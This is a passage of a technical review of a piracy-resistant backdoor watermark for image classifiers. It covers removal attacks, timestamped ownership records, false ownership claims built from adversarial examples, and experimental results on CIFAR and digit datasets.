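|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 labelled pictures | 93.3% → 91.4% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 unlabelled pictures from another collection | 93.3% → 90.1% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 93.3% → 90.0% | 3% |
| Digits | 1,000 labelled pictures | 99.2% → 98.8% | 8% |
| Digits | None | 99.2% → 97.3% | 8% |
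| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 labelled pictures | 73.7% → 71.0% | 3% |

All these scores are far below the 80% that the Chicago test requires, and the attack lowered normal accuracy by at most 3.3 points. The paper's headline claim, that the attack erases all ten watermarks, is true on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labelled pictures. By the same criterion, the attack erased only six of the ten on digits and three on CIFAR-100. The Chicago watermark was among those erased both times, so it seems to be one of the easier ones to remove.

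However, Lu and colleagues may have tested only half of the design. They describe true embedding, in which the model learns to link a set of extreme pixel values to one fixed label, but never mention null embedding. They also group the design with watermarks whose marked pictures all share one label, whereas null embedding leaves each picture with its own label.

Lu and colleagues also used fewer marked pictures, equal to 1% of the training set, and say that this follows the original paper. But the final version of *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* lists 10% for CIFAR-10 and 50% for digits. On CIFAR-10, Lu and colleagues therefore used about 500 marked pictures instead of about 5,000. A model trained on fewer marked pictures may forget them more easily.

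The result still counts against the full design, because erasing the true embedding is enough to defeat the owner's claim. Null embedding could help only if training the two together made the true embedding harder to erase, and nobody seems to have tested this against the new attack.

The same experiments also contain some evidence in the design's favour. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the marked CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 pictures, the model with the Chicago mark lost 27 points of normal accuracy, while those with the other nine watermarks lost between 3 and 11. On CIFAR-100, the Chicago-marked model's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 12.5%. This looks like the link between watermark and normal accuracy that the Chicago group had predicted.

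Another possible explanation is batch normalisation, which the networks for both CIFAR tasks use. It rescales the signals inside a network using averages recorded during training. Pictures with huge pixel values could distort those averages, and fine-tuning on ordinary pictures would then change them abruptly. The digit network had no batch normalisation, and fine-tuning left its normal accuracy at 99.1% and its watermark accuracy at 100%. However, recognising digits is also an easier task, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

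Li and colleagues had looked for weaknesses of this kind. They ran the standard Neural Cleanse and a version that searched the full range from −2,000 to +2,000. The wider search flagged 6 of 60 marked models and 11 of 60 unmarked ones, and it gave the wrong target label for the marked models it flagged. This was a fair test of whether a thief could find the backdoor with the tools of 2020, but the later attack succeeded and did not require identifying the exact block.

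### Other shapes for the pattern

Altınay looked at whether the square block costs more accuracy than it has to. The study, a bachelor's thesis submitted at Delft University of Technology in June 2024, compares the square with four other arrangements of about 36 pixels. It uses null embedding alone and averages five training runs for each shape. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Pattern | Normal accuracy | Score on the null test |
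|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 82.91% | 12.1% |
| Square | 82.44% | 96.7% |
| Scattered at random | 82.61% | 66.5% |
| Along the top and left edges | 82.60% | 99.5% |
| Circle | 83.01% | 95.5% |
| Triangle | 82.79% | 99.4% |

The circle did slightly better than no watermark, which is almost certainly chance. It beat the square by 0.57 points, or about 2.7 standard errors. That lead would be fairly convincing if the circle had been the only alternative, but it was the best of four. On digits, every version scored between 99.38% and 99.44%, and the circle scored lowest. These results give no good evidence that a different shape reduces the loss of accuracy.

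The shape affects how well the network learns the pattern. Scattered pixels scored only 66.5%, so an owner who used them would fail an 80% threshold. The edge pattern scored best, but its position is the same for every owner instead of depending on the signature. There is no target label either, so only the 2^36 possible bit patterns distinguish one owner from another. At the rate assumed earlier of 100,000 signatures a second, an attacker could find a signature that matches a known pattern in about eight days on one core.

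The digit results suggest that true embedding is necessary, though Altınay considers it unnecessary. Unmarked digit models averaged 95% on the null test, so under an 80% threshold almost anyone could claim almost any of them. Some false claims would probably pass even a 99% threshold, because the unmarked models' scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

### Would a dated record be enough?

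The case for piracy resistance assumes that a judge who finds two working watermarks in one model cannot tell which came first. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, argue that a timestamped commitment solves this problem. The owner seals a record of their identity, the model, the test pictures and the expected labels, and has it dated in a way a judge can check, such as by posting it on a public bulletin board.

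If two people later claim the same model, the one with the earlier record is treated as its owner. A pirate cannot have the earlier record, because the owner registers the model before letting anyone else have it. Liu and colleagues conclude that this defeats all the usual ways of forging a watermark, including training a second one into a stolen model. They add that the record can contain the owner's identity, so the watermark does not have to encode it.

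In discussing an earlier watermark called DAWN, Li and colleagues had already objected to letting the first registration decide ownership, because an attacker who registers before the true owner would win. That is a real risk if an insider leaks the model early or the owner forgets to register. But an owner can avoid it by registering before release, which takes much less work than retraining a model to include a null embedding.

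The record has to cover the model as well as the watermark. If it covered only the watermark, a pirate could register a pattern in January, wait for the owner to register and release a model in February, and then train the January pattern into a stolen copy, and the pirate would have the older record. Under Liu and colleagues' scheme, a judge could open the January record and see that it does not contain the disputed model. Null embedding would also prevent this if it works as claimed, because training the January pattern into the stolen copy would ruin it.

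The date in the Chicago design's signed string doesn't prove when the string was signed, because the owner writes the date and could backdate it. The owner can easily fix this by posting a hash of the signature and the finished model where others can see when it appeared.

This makes piracy resistance most useful to owners who have no such record. There may be many of them, as Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a timestamp. They call timestamping a strong assumption because someone trustworthy has to run the service. But the design cannot help most of these owners, since they would have to train their models again to add the watermark. It helps an owner who watermarks a model from the start of training but does not register it before release, which would be unusual.

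### Does a second watermark help a thief?

Lee, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that a thief gains much from piracy, even without timestamps. They tested 11 watermarking schemes, not including the Chicago design, against six kinds of attack, and all 11 were vulnerable to piracy. This supports the Chicago group's claim that piracy was a general weakness, which the group had shown for only two earlier schemes that mark behaviour.

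Yet Lee and colleagues think researchers need not test for piracy on its own. If a thief adds a watermark and the owner's still works, both can claim the model, and the thief needs further proof to win. Lee and colleagues see no reason for a thief to add a watermark without also attacking the owner's.

A judge could ask each party for a copy of the model that contains their own watermark and not the other's. The owner has the file from before the theft. The thief only received a copy with the owner's mark, so every version the thief can produce contains that mark unless the thief has removed it. Asking for a copy with no watermark at all would be less fair. An owner who adds a watermark to a finished model can keep the earlier version, but an owner who uses null embedding has marked the model from the start and may never have had an unmarked one.

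The request for a copy with only one's own mark stops working once a thief can erase the owner's watermark and add another, because both sides can then produce such a copy. Null embedding might matter most against this takeover attack. If some of it survives the removal, it could still prevent the thief from adding a new mark. Testing this would be more informative than another test of simple piracy, but neither the Chicago group nor Lu and colleagues report doing so.

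Even then, the benefit would be limited. Removing the owner's watermark leaves the owner without proof, and a thief who just wants to use or sell the model doesn't need to add a second watermark, which is useful only to someone who wants to be recognised as the owner.

Lee and colleagues also complain that watermark designers choose which attacks to test. Ten of the 11 original studies covered at most three of the six attacks that Lee and colleagues list. The Chicago paper covers four: fine-tuning, pruning, piracy and copying the model through its answers. It does not test evasion, in which the thief's service detects the owner's test queries and withholds the model's true answers. The paper's test queries would be very easy to detect because they contain pixel values of +2,000.

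### Accusers whose models were never stolen

Timestamps allow a different kind of fraud, in which someone registers a claim now and later uses it against a company that trained its model independently. Liu and colleagues consider this the harder problem because the false accuser has the earlier record.

Their accuser relies on adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. These pictures often fool other models trained for the same task. The accuser prepares 100 of them and registers them with the wrong answers as if they were a watermark. When a competitor later releases a model, many of the pictures fool it too, and the judge sees what looks like the accuser's watermark.

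In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the accuser's model and the victim's had different structures and training pictures. The victim's model gave the registered wrong answers to 94.3% of the pictures. The ownership test of Adi and colleagues would have required only 29% at a moderate threshold and 48% at a strict one. Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on Amazon's commercial face-analysis service, knowing nothing about its training, and reached 68.4% against thresholds of 42.4% and 59%. At the moderate threshold, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes they tested.

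They list the Chicago design as vulnerable but did not test it in their experiments. They reason that it differs from Adi's only in how the owner selects the test pictures, so the same attack should work. That reasoning overlooks the authority's role in the design by Li and colleagues, which is to supply the test pictures and compute the block from the claimant's signature. An accuser who follows that procedure cannot alter the pictures or choose the block directly. The protection would disappear if a court let the accuser bring their own marked pictures.

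The accuser can still choose which string to sign. By signing many strings, the accuser could look for a block that passes on several independently trained models, then register it and hope that it also passes on a competitor's future model. This is harder than searching as a thief who already has the target model. The block must also pass both halves of the test, which the small changes in Liu's pictures did not have to do, but a determined accuser could try millions of strings.

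Liu and colleagues suggest a check that would suit this design well. The judge trains several independent models for the same task and tests the claimed watermark on them. If the watermark passes on those models too, the judge rejects the claim. This would catch a block that works only because it sits in an unimportant corner of the picture. Training the extra models would take little computing for a model that reads digits, but a judge could hardly train several versions of a large commercial model.

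### The design's place in later work

Researchers still treat the Chicago design as a standard watermarking scheme, but they mostly see it as a backdoor with unusual pixel values. Liu and colleagues, who took their 11 schemes from four earlier surveys, classify it as a simple backdoor that does not depend on the model. They describe it without mentioning null embedding. Lu and colleagues call it mainstream and say all ten of their schemes appeared at top conferences, although this one does not seem to have. Lee and colleagues left it out, possibly because they chose schemes from top venues.

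The Chicago group hoped to make null embedding's watermark carry over into copies that a thief trains on the model's answers. They hoped to do this by borrowing from entangled watermarks, a design that makes a network process marked and ordinary pictures in similar ways. Lu and colleagues have since erased entangled watermarks on CIFAR-10 while lowering normal accuracy by less than one point, and Liu and colleagues have made successful false claims against them.

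Passport layers are a closer parallel. Their inventors claimed that an attacker could not substitute a new passport without making the model worse. According to Liu and colleagues, Chen and colleagues showed in 2023 that an attacker can do so and keep high accuracy. Null embedding depends on the same kind of claim. The evidence for it is that the attackers' training methods failed in 2020, so a better method could overturn it too.

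Li and colleagues mention text as future work, but the design doesn't carry over directly to language models, because null embedding depends on inputs that can take extremely large values. A language model receives text as entries from a fixed vocabulary, and no entry corresponds to an extreme pixel value. An owner could put extreme values into the numbers that represent words inside the model, but verifying the watermark would then require access to the model's internals, and a thief could change how those numbers are produced.
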